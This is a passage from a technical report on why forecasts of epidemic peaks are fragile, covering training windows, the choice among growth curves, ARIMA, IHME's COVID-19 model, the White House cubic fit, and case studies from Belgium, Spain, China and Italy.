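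Even with long training windows, results can depend on the window's length. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) fitted a model in which people's cooperation with precautions responds to the epidemic, using windows of 90, 120 and 150 days. For Texas, the 90-day fit implied that cooperation would dominate, with repeated oscillations. The 120-day fit implied a different pattern of behaviour and higher infections, while the 150-day fit again implied cooperation, but with oscillations that die out. The confidence bands narrowed as the window grew, but they covered only the uncertainty within each window, not the disagreement between windows.

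*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* fitted Gompertz curves to the DRC's cumulative cases in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. In all four checks against later reports, the fits had predicted too few cases.

### Rules for choosing a window

**Fixing the length in advance.** *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers*

In one 2020 example of this approach, modellers refitted their models for every country on a rolling 28-day window, which they judged a good compromise between a close fit and robustness to sudden changes. A rule like this stops the modeller from choosing a start date because of how the chart looks, but the same length will suit some weeks and not others. She and colleagues estimated growth rates for US counties from windows of 14, 7 and 2 days and used them to forecast cases a week ahead. The median errors, on a logarithmic scale, were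 0.240, 0.213 and 0.175 respectively. The two-day window was best overall, but other lengths beat it on many days. A fixed rule also doesn't prevent the parabola's false peak, because a 28-day rule applied on day 28 of the example selects exactly the window that produces it.

Bao and colleagues kept the whole series but let the weight of each day shrink geometrically with its age, which they called training on the tail. This avoids a sharp cutoff between days that count fully and days that don't count at all. But if weights shrink by 10% a day, all past days together carry the weight of only ten full days, so the fit is noisy, as it is with a short window. The modeller still has to choose how fast the weights shrink, which amounts to choosing a window length.

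**Splitting the series where transmission changed.** In the example, a modeller who knew that growth had stopped on day 15 would fit the flat days separately and avoid the false peak. Bao and colleagues split the deaths data at the date of the stay-at-home order plus the usual time from infection to death. Parolini and colleagues split the Italian autumn into ten phases, mostly four days after new rules, to allow for incubation. Four parameters could differ in each phase and six stayed constant, for a total of 46. The shortest phase lasted five days.

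If no known event marks the change, the modeller has to detect it from the counts, which takes time. Suppose the growth rate drops from 0.077 to zero at 100 cases a day. Even if the modeller knows which date to test, the 95% interval for the new rate excludes the old rate only after about five days with counting noise alone, or eight days if the variance is five times the mean. A smaller drop takes longer to detect. A model fitted only to the days since the last change usually continues the present trend, because it assumes that no further change is coming.

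The modeller can choose the window length with a rolling-origin test, which means forecasting from each past date with several lengths and keeping the one with the smallest error. Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, did this for the renewal model. For each window length, they added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model had given, each day, to the next day's count, and they chose the length with the highest total.

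Their method selected a two-day window for pandemic influenza in Baltimore in 1918 and SARS in Hong Kong in 2003, whereas earlier researchers had recommended seven days after looking at several lengths. With the two-day window, 8–10% more of the daily counts fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The seven-day window misjudged the SARS peak and underestimated influenza cases around the height of the epidemic. In simulations, the selected window lengthened while transmission was steady and shortened quickly after an abrupt change in transmission.

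The shorter window also made the estimates of Rt much noisier. Parag and Donnelly suspect that the counts were more variable than their Poisson model allows, which led the method to choose a very short window. Short windows also did best in *TW-SIR*, which tried lengths from 3 to 30 days. The best was 4 days for Italy and Spain, 5 for France, 6 for Germany and Brazil and 7 for China and South Korea. However, the gain from tuning can be small. When She and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a new length each day, either for the whole country or for each county, the median error stayed at 0.175. *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation* (2022) set each window's length from the quality of the previous two fits and got results similar to those from fixed windows.

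A window chosen because it forecasts tomorrow's count well may be a poor one for dating a peak, because even next week's count is little help in predicting the peak date. A useful test has to include longer forecast horizons and forecasts made from different phases of the epidemic. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) has a suitable design. It moves fixed 10-day windows through each wave in six steps, covering growth, peak and decline, and also uses longer windows that grow from 30 to 80 days, with forecasts up to 30 days ahead. A new outbreak can't be used for this kind of test because it has no earlier peak to learn from.

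Instead of choosing one window, the modeller can fit several and average the forecasts. This makes the result less dependent on any single start date, but the average may be an outcome that none of the fits supports. In the example, windows that end on day 28 and start on days 1, 4, 8, 11, 13 and 15 give an average of 52 cases on day 42, which matches neither a continued plateau nor the steep fall in most of the separate forecasts. The windows also share most of their data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

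She and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each county's growth rate as a weighted average of daily changes in that county and in others with similar characteristics. The median error fell to 0.126. The method beat the fixed windows only after April 2020, when enough data from other counties had accumulated, so it would help little early in an outbreak with few affected districts.

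### The minimum check

Whatever rule the modeller uses to choose the window, refitting the model with the start and end moved by several days takes a few minutes. The table shows the results for the parabola in the example.

| Training window | Fitted peak | Forecast for day 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–28 | Day 22.4 | 38 |
| Days 4–28 | Day 21.9 | 33 |
| Days 8–28 | Day 21.8 | 32 |
| Days 11–28 | Day 22.1 | 42 |
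| Days 13–28 | Day 22.5 | 64 |
| Days 15–28 | None | 100 |
| Days 1–25 | Day 21.7 | 33 |
| Days 1–21 | Day 22.8 | 42 |
| Days 1–18 | Day 31.7 | 122 |

Seven of the nine windows give peak dates within about a day of each other, but this does not confirm the date. Each of the seven includes either the growth and at least a week of the plateau, or the end of the growth and all of the plateau, and the parabola turns the bend between them into a peak every time. The forecasts for day 42 from these seven windows differ by a factor of two. The peak dates diverge only when the window starts after the bend or ends soon after it.

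The check should include at least one window that lies entirely within the flat stretch and one that ends a week or more before the latest data. The modeller should publish the ranges of peak dates and forecast counts, and say how many windows gave no peak.

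## Choosing the curve

After choosing the window, the modeller chooses a formula to fit to the data in it. Formulas that give similar curves for the past few weeks can give very different forecasts of the decline, because each is based on a different relationship between the rise and fall in cases.

### How a growth curve sets the size of the decline

The Richards equation covers the common growth curves:

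C′ = rC[1 − (C/K)^a]

C is the cumulative count, C′ is the number of new cases per day, r is the initial growth rate, K is the final total, and a is a shape parameter. Early on, C is small compared with K, so the bracket is close to 1 and cases grow at the rate r. As C approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and the epidemic ends. Setting a = 1 gives the logistic curve. As a approaches 0, with the product of r and a held constant, the Richards curve becomes the Gompertz curve.

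To find the peak, differentiate the equation with respect to time:

C″ = r[1 − (1 + a)(C/K)^a] C′

Daily cases peak when C″ is zero. Since C′ is positive, the bracket must be zero, so (C/K)^a = 1/(1 + a), and the cumulative count at the peak is

C = K(1 + a)^(−1/a)

For the logistic curve, the peak comes at K/2. For the Gompertz curve, (1 + a)^(1/a) approaches e, about 2.718, so the peak comes at K/e, or about 37% of the final total. The table shows what each curve implies if we assume the peak falls at 2,000 cumulative cases.

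| Shape parameter a | Share of the final total at the peak | Implied final total | Cases still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 3,460 | 1,460 |
| 1 (logistic) | 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 5,190 | 3,190 |
| Near 0 (Gompertz) | 37% | 5,440 | 3,440 |

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve therefore changes the forecast of future cases by 1,440, even if the modeller has the date of the peak exactly right. The fits that predicted too few cases in the DRC's 2026 Ebola outbreak used the Gompertz curve, which places a larger share of cases after the peak than the logistic curve does.

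The shape parameter a also controls how fast cases fall. The growth rate of daily cases, C″/C′, starts at r and ends at −ra. With a logistic curve (a = 1), cases that first grew by 10% a day eventually fall by about 10% a day, while with a = 0.5 they eventually fall by about 5% a day.

Before the peak, a growth curve can be used to forecast it only from how much growth has slowed. Suppose that daily cases are growing at half their initial rate and that the cumulative count is 1,000. The formula for the growth rate then puts the peak at 1,000 × 2^(1/a) cumulative cases, which is 2,000 for the logistic curve (a = 1), 4,000 if a = 0.5, and 16,000 if a = 0.25. All three curves match the present count and growth rate, so the estimate of the peak depends on a, which the early data barely constrain.

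The next table compares a logistic and a Gompertz curve that both peak at 100 cases a day with 2,000 cumulative cases.

| Days from the peak | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | 22 | 19 |
| −14 | 63 | 73 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 63 | 82 |
| 28 | 22 | 52 |
| 42 | 6 | 29 |

Before the peak, the curves never differ by more than 10 cases a day. If the variance of the counts is five times the mean, the standard deviation at 70 cases a day is about 19, so the difference is easy to miss. But four weeks after the peak, the Gompertz curve gives more than twice as many cases.

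### What time-series models do at longer horizons

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA have no built-in peak, so their forecasts depend on which level or slope they extend. If the latest smoothed count is 100 cases a day and has been rising by 4 a day, the four versions below give very different forecasts.

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing (level only) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
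| Damped trend (each day's rise is 90% of the previous one) | 119 | 128 | 134 |
| Linear trend | 128 | 156 | 212 |
| Linear trend in the logarithm (4% a day) | 132 | 175 | 306 |

None of these forecasts turns down. They would fall only if the slope were already negative at the forecast origin, meaning counts had started falling.

An ARIMA model has three settings, p, d and q. The modeller replaces the series with its day-to-day changes d times, and the model then uses p earlier values and q earlier forecast errors. For daily counts, the forecast levels off if d = 1 and there is no constant. With d = 1 and a constant, it is a straight line that follows the average slope of the training window. With d = 2 and no constant, it continues the recent slope.

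An ARIMA model can predict a turn in two other situations. If d = 0, the forecast drifts back to the average of the window, so a series that averages 60 and has just reached 100 will appear to have peaked, whether or not the epidemic has. A model that uses two or more earlier values, or seasonal terms, can also repeat past cycles. This helps with influenza, which recurs yearly, but a new epidemic has no earlier cycles.

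Kufel (2020), in *ARIMA-based forecasting of the dynamics of confirmed Covid-19 cases*, fitted ARIMA models to cumulative counts in 32 European countries. Each country had six training windows, all starting at its first case and ending on dates from 15 March to 24 May 2020. ARIMA(1,2,0) scored best on a standard selection criterion in over 80% of the fits. Differencing cumulative counts twice is the same as differencing daily counts once, so if the model includes a constant, its forecast of daily cases eventually follows their average slope since the first case.

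That average stays positive until daily cases return to where they started. If cases climb from 0 to 100 a day in 60 days and then fall to 60 over the next 20, the average slope is still +0.75 a day, even though cases are now falling by 2 a day. Kufel's seven-day forecasts were too low while epidemics grew and too high while they declined. Models with two or three earlier values sometimes forecast too low in the decline, predicting a falling cumulative total, which is impossible.

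The reported errors were above 5–10% during growth and below 2% during decline, but these are percentages of the cumulative case count. If a country has 100,000 cases and adds 500 a day, a forecast of no new cases for the next week has an average error of about 2%.

### Daily or cumulative counts

Many modellers fit growth curves to cumulative counts because the line is smooth, since each total includes all the earlier ones. If day 5 has 20 extra cases by chance, the total is 20 too high on every later day. Ordinary least squares assumes each day's error is independent, so it counts the same chance excess repeatedly as new evidence.

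The effect is large even in the simplest case. Suppose an epidemic produces 100 cases a day for 30 days, with counting noise only, and a modeller estimates the daily number by fitting a straight line to the cumulative counts. The estimate has a true standard error of about 2 cases a day, but the least-squares formula gives about 0.3, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about one time in five. Averaging the 30 daily counts gives a standard error of 1.8, so the cumulative fit is slightly less accurate than the average but appears about six times more precise. The understatement of the error grows with the square root of the number of days in the window.

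Nguyen, Braeye and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate phenomenological models for real-time short-term forecasts of hospital capacity*, call fitting curves to cumulative counts outdated and cite simulations in which it greatly overstated confidence in parameters and forecasts. They fit daily counts instead and allow for overdispersion. The same growth curve can be used, since its derivative gives daily cases. Hsieh and Cheng's interval of 142 to 146 cases for SARS in Toronto came from a curve for the cumulative count, which is probably one reason it was so narrow.

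### Why a close fit says little about the forecast

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for. In the example of 100 cases a day, the straight line fitted to the cumulative counts has an R² of about 0.9997, but this shows only that a running total rises. A straight line fitted to the daily counts has an R² near zero, because they have no trend.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is more useful because it penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC means that a model fits the data better for its complexity. AIC can't compare a model of cumulative counts with a model of daily counts, because the two are fitted to different data. It also measures fit only within the training window, whereas the logistic and Gompertz curves differ mostly after it. For forecasting a decline, a rolling-origin test that includes earlier peaks is better evidence.

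### IHME's bell curve

On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every US state. The White House used them in its planning. Aravkin (2020), one of the modellers, describes the model's main formula as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve for daily deaths. The curve has a level, a peak date and a width. It is symmetric, so half of all deaths come before the peak and the fall mirrors the rise.

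The logarithm of a bell curve, or Gaussian, is a parabola, so after the peak deaths fall by a growing percentage each day, as in the training-window example. In a logistic decline, the daily percentage fall settles at a constant value. IHME's technical appendix, *Appendix B* (2020), says the team chose the Gaussian over the logistic because it fitted the available data better, and preferred such formulas partly because they "impose rigid assumptions that make forecasting more stable".

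Few places had passed their peak when the team made that choice, and Wuhan's curve was the most complete. The model estimated each state's peak date partly from the timing of its social distancing measures, scaled so that Wuhan's value was 1. The team also assumed that states would keep their measures and add the missing ones within a week, which it later changed to three weeks.

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that the model was not based on how infections spread, and that distancing would probably not work equally well everywhere. They compared it to Farr's law, an old method that fits a bell curve to the start of an epidemic. They also noted that the expected total for New York rose from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. By 4 May, IHME (2020) was projecting 32,132, which was above the upper limit of both earlier ranges.

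The daily intervals also did badly. According to research cited in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020), the 95% intervals for deaths in each state from 29 March to 2 April contained only 27% to 51% of the recorded counts. This was probably partly because the team fitted cumulative deaths and derived its intervals from that fit. From 5 April, it based the intervals on the errors the model made when refitted to earlier data. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* reports that coverage then rose above 95%, but *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that it was still too low in New York State.

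According to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, replied that the changes in the forecasts were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". That is true of the national total, since each later central forecast in the table lies inside the first range. But the first range was wide, with an upper limit four times its lower one.

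| Forecast published | US deaths by early August 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,188–175,965 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378–207,364 |

The forecasts were less accurate about the shape of the decline. According to *What were they thinking?* (2020), a post on the blog Just the Social Facts, the 27 March forecast gave about 500 deaths a day for mid-May and the 5 April forecast gave 150 to 200. The count for 15 May was 1,491.

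IHME had begun to change the curve in April. *Appendix B* reports that many places had wider or lopsided peaks, so the team replaced the single bell with a weighted sum of 13 copies whose peaks were two days apart. This allowed only a limited plateau. The last copy peaked 12 days after the original bell, so every forecast still had to decline from then on. On 4 May, the team raised the number of copies to 29 and combined the curve with a model of disease transmission, which could produce a new rise if people had more contact.

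IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) defended the original model as a tool for predicting when hospitals would be busiest. It attributed the near-doubling of projected deaths mainly to states lifting restrictions that the model had assumed would last at least through May. It also acknowledged "flatter and longer peaks". The Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, argued that the 29 copies alone could explain a substantial part of the increase, because they slowed the assumed decline. IHME made both changes in one release, so the published totals don't show how much each contributed. But the team had described flat peaks in April, when most restrictions were still in force, so reopening can't be the whole explanation.

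### The White House's "cubic fit"

On 5 May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily US deaths on Twitter. It showed three IHME forecasts and a red line labelled "cubic fit", which peaked in mid-April and fell almost to zero in mid-May. Kevin Hassett, the White House adviser who made the fit, described it as "a canned function in Excel, a cubic polynomial", according to Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020).

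The Council did not publish the formula, and outside experts proposed several, including a spline and the exponential of a parabola. StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, gives a reconstruction that reproduces the line, with t as the day of the year:

log(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865

This formula puts the peak in deaths on 20 April. It gives about 800 deaths for 5 May, when more than 2,000 Americans died, and about 70 for 15 May. The daily rate of decline rises from 17% to 32% between those two dates because the negative t³ term outgrows the others. For the same reason, the formula's values rise steeply going back in time, reaching about 30 million deaths for 1 December 2019. StatsChat points out that the fitting process doesn't distinguish forward from backward extrapolation, so the forecast for June has little more basis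 than the estimate for December.

Tomas Philipson, the Council's acting chair, replied that critics were confusing smoothing with forecasting. Smoothing was a reasonable aim, because reported deaths dipped every weekend. But smoothing doesn't require extending a line past the last day of data, and the red line ran to the end of May, next to three forecasts.

The cubic was also a poor choice for smoothing. Just the Social Facts refitted the data and found that adding a fourth power of time improved the fit significantly, with a t-ratio of 5.9, while a fifth power did not. The better-fitting curve fell more slowly after the peak and looked more like IHME's pessimistic forecast of 4 May. But the author extended it to 15 May to show why nobody should use polynomials for prediction. The best-fitting polynomial would have corrected the smoothing without making the forecast usable.

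### Changing curves as Belgian admissions levelled off

A modeller can use a simple formula early in an epidemic and more flexible ones as data come in, rather than one formula throughout. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in Belgium from March to June 2020. They began with an exponential curve, then used a logistic curve for the daily count, which rises to a plateau and stays there. Next they used a logistic curve for the cumulative count, which makes daily admissions follow a symmetric bell curve, and finally the Richards curve, which allows admissions to fall more slowly than they rose.

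They scored the forecasts with a rolling-origin test. The error measure divides the gap between forecast and actual admissions by the average of the two, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast that is 25% too high scores 0.22, and one that is three times the actual figure scores 1. The measure averages over many simulated forecasts, so a wide spread also raises the score.

| Data up to | Curve | Error, 5 days | Error, 7 days | Error, 10 days |
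|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Exponential | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 20 March | Exponential | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 20 March | Plateau | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 28 March | Plateau | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 April | Plateau | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 April | Symmetric bell | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 6 April | Plateau | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 6 April | Symmetric bell | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10 April | Symmetric bell | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
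| 10 April | Richards | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 14 April | Symmetric bell | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 14 April | Richards | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Changing curves helped. On 20 March the plateau curve's error at 10 days was about half the exponential's, and on 10 April the Richards curve's error was less than a third of the bell curve's. The Richards fit also gave a good early estimate of the admissions still to come. With data up to 10 April, a version of the model that also used bed occupancy estimated that 38% of the wave's admissions came before the peak, close to the Gompertz share and far from the bell curve's 50%. Its estimate of the wave's total later settled at around 17,245 admissions, compared with an actual total of 17,388.

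None of the curves forecast the peak in advance. Estimates of its date and height became stable only at the end of March, when admissions were about to peak. In the first days of April, the plateau was the most accurate curve, even though it cannot decline. The bell curve was the first in the sequence that could give a peak date, and it made the worst forecasts on every date when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with another curve. They advise against fitting the Richards curve from the start, since several curves can match the early data and give very different peaks, and they recommend forecasting only 5 to 10 days ahead.

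The rule for changing curves also favoured the wrong curve at the most important moment. Nguyen and colleagues compared the current curve with the next one using WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC, and took a gap of more than 2 points as a reason to switch. On 6 April, the bell had a better WAIC than the plateau by 2.8 points, but the bell's five-day error was four times as large. In the version that included bed occupancy, the two curves were almost tied. The rule for near-ties is to publish both forecasts as the best and worst cases, which would have given hospitals a sensible warning.

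The test covers one wave in one country, and the rule only allows moves forward through the sequence. If admissions rise again during the Richards phase, the modeller has to start a new sequence and decide from the same noisy counts when the new wave began.

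## Saying when the peak will come, and how sure one can be

Fitting a curve to a few weeks of counts produces a single peak date or none, without showing how far that date would have moved if the counts had been slightly different. The date can move a long way because it depends on how fast growth is slowing, which is hard to estimate from a few weeks of counts.

### How a small error becomes a large one

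The epidemic in the earlier example has 100 new cases today and is growing by 5% a day. If a parabola fitted to the logarithms of the counts has downward curvature c, the growth rate falls by 2c a day and the peak is 0.05/(2c) days away.

| c | Days until the peak | New cases at the peak, if there are 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | 14 | 142 |
| 0.0010 | 25 | 187 |
| 0.0002 | 125 | 2,276 |
| 0 or less | Never | No peak |

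The differences between these values of c are within ordinary error. For n daily counts averaging m cases, the standard error of c is about √(180/(m n⁵)), multiplied by the square root of the variance-to-mean ratio. With 28 days at 100 cases a day and a ratio of 1.5, that is 0.0004. If the fit gives c = 0.0010, the 95% interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0018, and the peak could be anywhere from 14 to 125 days away. If the variance is five times the mean, the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with growth that isn't slowing at all.

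The error in the peak date is also lopsided, because c is in the denominator. An error of 0.0008 in c moves the forecast peak 11 days earlier or 100 days later, depending on its direction.

Waiting helps, since the standard error of c falls from 0.0023 with 14 days of data to 0.0004 with 28. But a longer window is more likely to span a change in transmission, and fitting a parabola across such a change produces a false peak. These calculations also assume that today's growth rate is known exactly and that growth keeps slowing at the same pace, so the real uncertainty is larger.

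### The lockdown model for Spain

Castro and colleagues ask in their title whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading, and their abstract begins, "No, they can't." Their argument rests on the SIR model with confinement. Each day, a share q of susceptible people enters confinement and a share p of confined people leaves it, to do essential jobs or because they ignore the rules. Infected people pass on the virus at a rate β and stop being active cases, through recovery or death, at a rate r + μ.

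While infections are a small part of the population, active cases grow at a rate equal to β times the unconfined share, minus (r + μ). The unconfined share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q), so the growth rate settles at βp/(p + q) − (r + μ). The threshold between growth and suppression is where this rate is zero.

They fitted the model to Spain's official counts up to 29 March 2020, taking 11 March, when schools closed, as the start of confinement. They used active cases and the sum of recoveries and deaths, because the separate figures for each were unreliable. The middle estimates were β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and r + μ = 0.021. The table below shows the peak dates their formula gives when only p changes.

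| p | Growth rate on 29 March | Eventual growth rate | Peak of active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | −2.1% | 29 April |
| 0.001 | 12.0% | −1.4% | 4 May |
| 0.002 | 12.2% | −0.8% | 12 May |
| 0.003 | 12.4% | −0.1% | 6 June |
| 0.004 | 12.6% | +0.5% | None |
| 0.007 | 13.2% | +2.2% | None |

Here "none" means that cases grow until the epidemic runs short of susceptible people. On 29 March, the growth rates in the six rows differ by less than two percentage points, and the numbers of active cases by about 11%. Nobody could have used the data available that day to tell the rows apart.

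Varying all the parameters together gave the 26% probability of a peak. This figure assumed that the measures of 29 March would stay in place, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, so the actual peak around 18 April doesn't show that 26% was too low. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have played an important role.

The forecasts stayed uncertain after the peak. Fits to data up to 18 April and 9 May had narrower ranges, but the actual counts diverged from the most likely path after about two weeks. Castro and colleagues also estimated when active cases would fall below 1,000, and the possible dates spanned about three months, centred on the end of October 2020. Spain stopped publishing recoveries on 17 May, so they couldn't follow the series after that. Adding data didn't always narrow the range, even with error-free synthetic counts.

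The exact figure of 26% is less reliable than the threshold. The middle estimates imply that each case would infect about 20 others without a lockdown, while Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues cite estimates of 2.5 to 4 for Italy. The gap is probably because Spain recorded recoveries slowly, which makes people appear infectious for weeks too long. Castro and colleagues accept that these fitted values need not match real biological rates. They found that forecasts varied most in regions close to the threshold, while several other regions had almost no chance of control under the first lockdown. A lockdown far stricter than the threshold requires should therefore make the peak more predictable.

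### The same limit in network models

Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, reached a similar conclusion for epidemics without a lockdown. They modelled a population as a network of groups, such as households or cities, with constant infection rates between them. Cumulative infections in such models approximately follow a logistic curve, so they studied how errors in the counts affect the curve's peak date and final total.

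A logistic curve has three parameters, so three equally spaced cumulative counts, y₁, y₂ and y₃, determine it. Prasse and colleagues define a growth metric:

Γ = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂

In pure exponential growth, each count is the same multiple of the one before, so Γ is zero. A logistic curve fits the three counts only if Γ is positive. The estimated final total depends on 1/Γ, and the estimated peak date depends on the logarithm of 1/Γ. Early in an epidemic, Γ is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in one count changes Γ by a large proportion.

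The table shows the results of the three-point formulas for a logistic epidemic with an initial growth rate of 0.1 per day, a final total of 10,000 cases and a peak on day 60. The only error in the data is in the latest count.

| Error in the latest count | Peak day, from days 0, 20 and 40 | Final total | Peak day, from days 0, 35 and 70 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 51 | 4,460 | 58 | 8,610 |
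| −5% | 55 | 6,290 | 59 | 9,290 |
| None | 60 | 10,000 | 60 | 10,000 |
| +5% | 68 | 21,500 | 61 | 10,740 |
| +10% | No peak | – | 62 | 11,520 |

Twenty days before the peak, a 10% error can remove the peak from the forecast, while ten days after the peak the same error moves the predicted date by two days. In an example by Prasse and colleagues, with faster growth and a peak on day 15, an error in the count on day 5 became more than 10,000 times larger in the estimate of the final total. They conclude that long-range forecasts are accurate only after new infections have peaked.

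Logistic curves were fitted to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in each of Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched the past data, but their forecasts were accurate for only about four days and their final totals were too low.

This case is optimistic because it assumes constant infection rates, and changing rates would add errors. But the calculation applies to logistic curves, and Prasse and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that more complex models would do no better. It also assumes that the forecaster knows only the counts. Someone who knows that a strict lockdown began last week has information that the counts don't yet reflect.

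### China, February 2020

Several studies nevertheless report dating a peak in advance. Their results depend heavily on which peak they mean.

On 28 January 2020, Zhong Nanshan, an expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, predicted that China's epidemic would peak in 7 to 10 days (4 to 7 February). *When will coronavirus peak?* (Kelland and Steenhuysen, 2020) reported that he had since moved his forecast to 10 to 14 days after 2 February (12 to 16 February). It also quoted Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, as saying, "If anybody tells you when it will peak, it's not worth it."

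Zhong's original forecast was right for new cases. Official totals in *The Framework for the Prediction of the Critical Turning Period* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2020) show 3,886 new cases on 4 February, a daily count exceeded only when China widened its case definition on 12 February. If Zhong meant active cases, his revised forecast was closer, because active cases peaked at 58,016 on 17 February. The news report doesn't specify which he meant.

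Yuan and colleagues made their own forecasts in real time, in reports dated 6 and 10 February. They argued that nobody can identify an exact turning point and predicted a "turning period" in mid to late February. The prediction was correct for active cases, but new cases had already peaked by the first report, and Wuhan had been in lockdown since 23 January.

Their supporting evidence is weaker than the forecast. They dated the start of the turning period to 1 February because total cases grew by less than 20% a day from then on, but their table gives 22% for that day. They also treated a 5.4% increase in traced contacts on 11 February as the highest that month, although the same table shows increases of 7% to 10% on the previous four days.

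In *A data-driven tool for tracking and predicting the course of COVID-19 epidemic*, Huang, Qiao and Tung (2020) made the boldest claim, that their method predicts turning points two weeks ahead to within two or three days. They divided each day's new cases by that day's recoveries. The logarithm of this ratio fell along a straight line, so they extended the line to zero, where recoveries equal new cases and active cases peak. For China outside Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, data up to 6 February gave a peak on 14 February, two days after the actual peak.

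This was a test in hindsight, posted on 30 March. New cases outside Hubei had peaked on 3 February, at 888, so the method predicted the peak in active cases after new cases had already begun to fall. Huang and colleagues' theory puts the active-case peak about half a hospital stay after the new-case peak, or six to seven days in China. The same applies to their forecast for South Korea. It was right to within a day, but it used recovery data from the first week of March, and they estimated that new cases had peaked on 3 March. Hospitals can use such a forecast to plan beds, but it doesn't predict when new cases will stop rising.

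### Italy, March 2020

Researchers disagree about when Italy's first wave peaked, even with all the data. The highest daily count came around 20 March, 29 days after the first reported case, but the curve in *On the use of growth models to understand epidemic outbreaks* peaked five days later. The logistic curve in *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* peaked around 23 March, and the curve in *Analysis of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Italy* peaked on 28 March. *Covid-19 Outbreak Progression in Italian Regions* (Distante, Piscitelli and Miani, 2020) put the peak on 29 March. A forecast that misses by five days may therefore be as accurate as the definition of the peak allows.

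Loli Piccolomini and Zama (2020), in *Monitoring Italian COVID-19 spread by a forced SEIRD model*, report that forecasts from data up to 27 March put the peaks in Lombardy and Emilia-Romagna within "very few days" of the real ones. This too was a hindsight test on active cases, and the forecasts began 18 days after the national lockdown, when Italy's new cases were at or near their peak. One of their two models also assumes that transmission keeps falling by a fixed percentage each day, which guarantees a peak eventually.

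Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues tested a Richards curve on Italy's national counts, using data that ended 10, 5, 2 and 1 days before the observed peak. In the table, a positive error means the predicted date was too late.

| Data ended | Error for deaths | Width of 95% interval | Error for new cases | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days before | −1 day | 37 days | +20 days | 106 days |
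| 5 days before | −3 days | 25 days | +17 days | 69 days |
| 2 days before | −4 days | 22 days | +1 day | 37 days |
| 1 day before | −3 days | 21 days | +2 days | 37 days |

The paper describes the predictions for both series as very accurate from five days before the peak. That is fair for deaths, but the prediction for new cases was 17 days off. The intervals contained the true dates, but a 37-day interval issued one day before the peak gives a hospital almost no guidance. Deaths follow cases, so part of their course is already fixed when the forecast is made.

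Forecasts made in real time did worse on the size of the epidemic. In early March, the model in *How Data Analytics and Big Data Can Help Scientists in Managing COVID-19* predicted that Italy's total would level off at 68,000 cases at the end of the month. By then the total was about 100,000, and it reached 219,070 by 10 May. On 1 April, after the peak, the logistic model in *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* gave a final total of 134,000 to 139,000 with 95% confidence and an R² of 0.9996. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* found errors sometimes as large as the predicted values in southern regions, where the epidemic began 3 to 14 days later than in the north. *A Note on the Evolution of Covid-19 in Italy* (2020) used a logistic forecast to place the peak "in the next few days", but acknowledged that the effect of the lockdown was still unknown.

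Lags between data series look more promising. *A Mathematical Dashboard for the Analysis of Italian COVID-19 Epidemic Data* (2020) dates the fastest growth in daily cases in Italy's second wave to 24 October and the corresponding peak for intensive care to 5 November, and proposes such lags as an early indicator. But there was no similar link in the first wave, so a forecaster would have to know in advance whether the lag will hold.

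### What the lockdowns contributed

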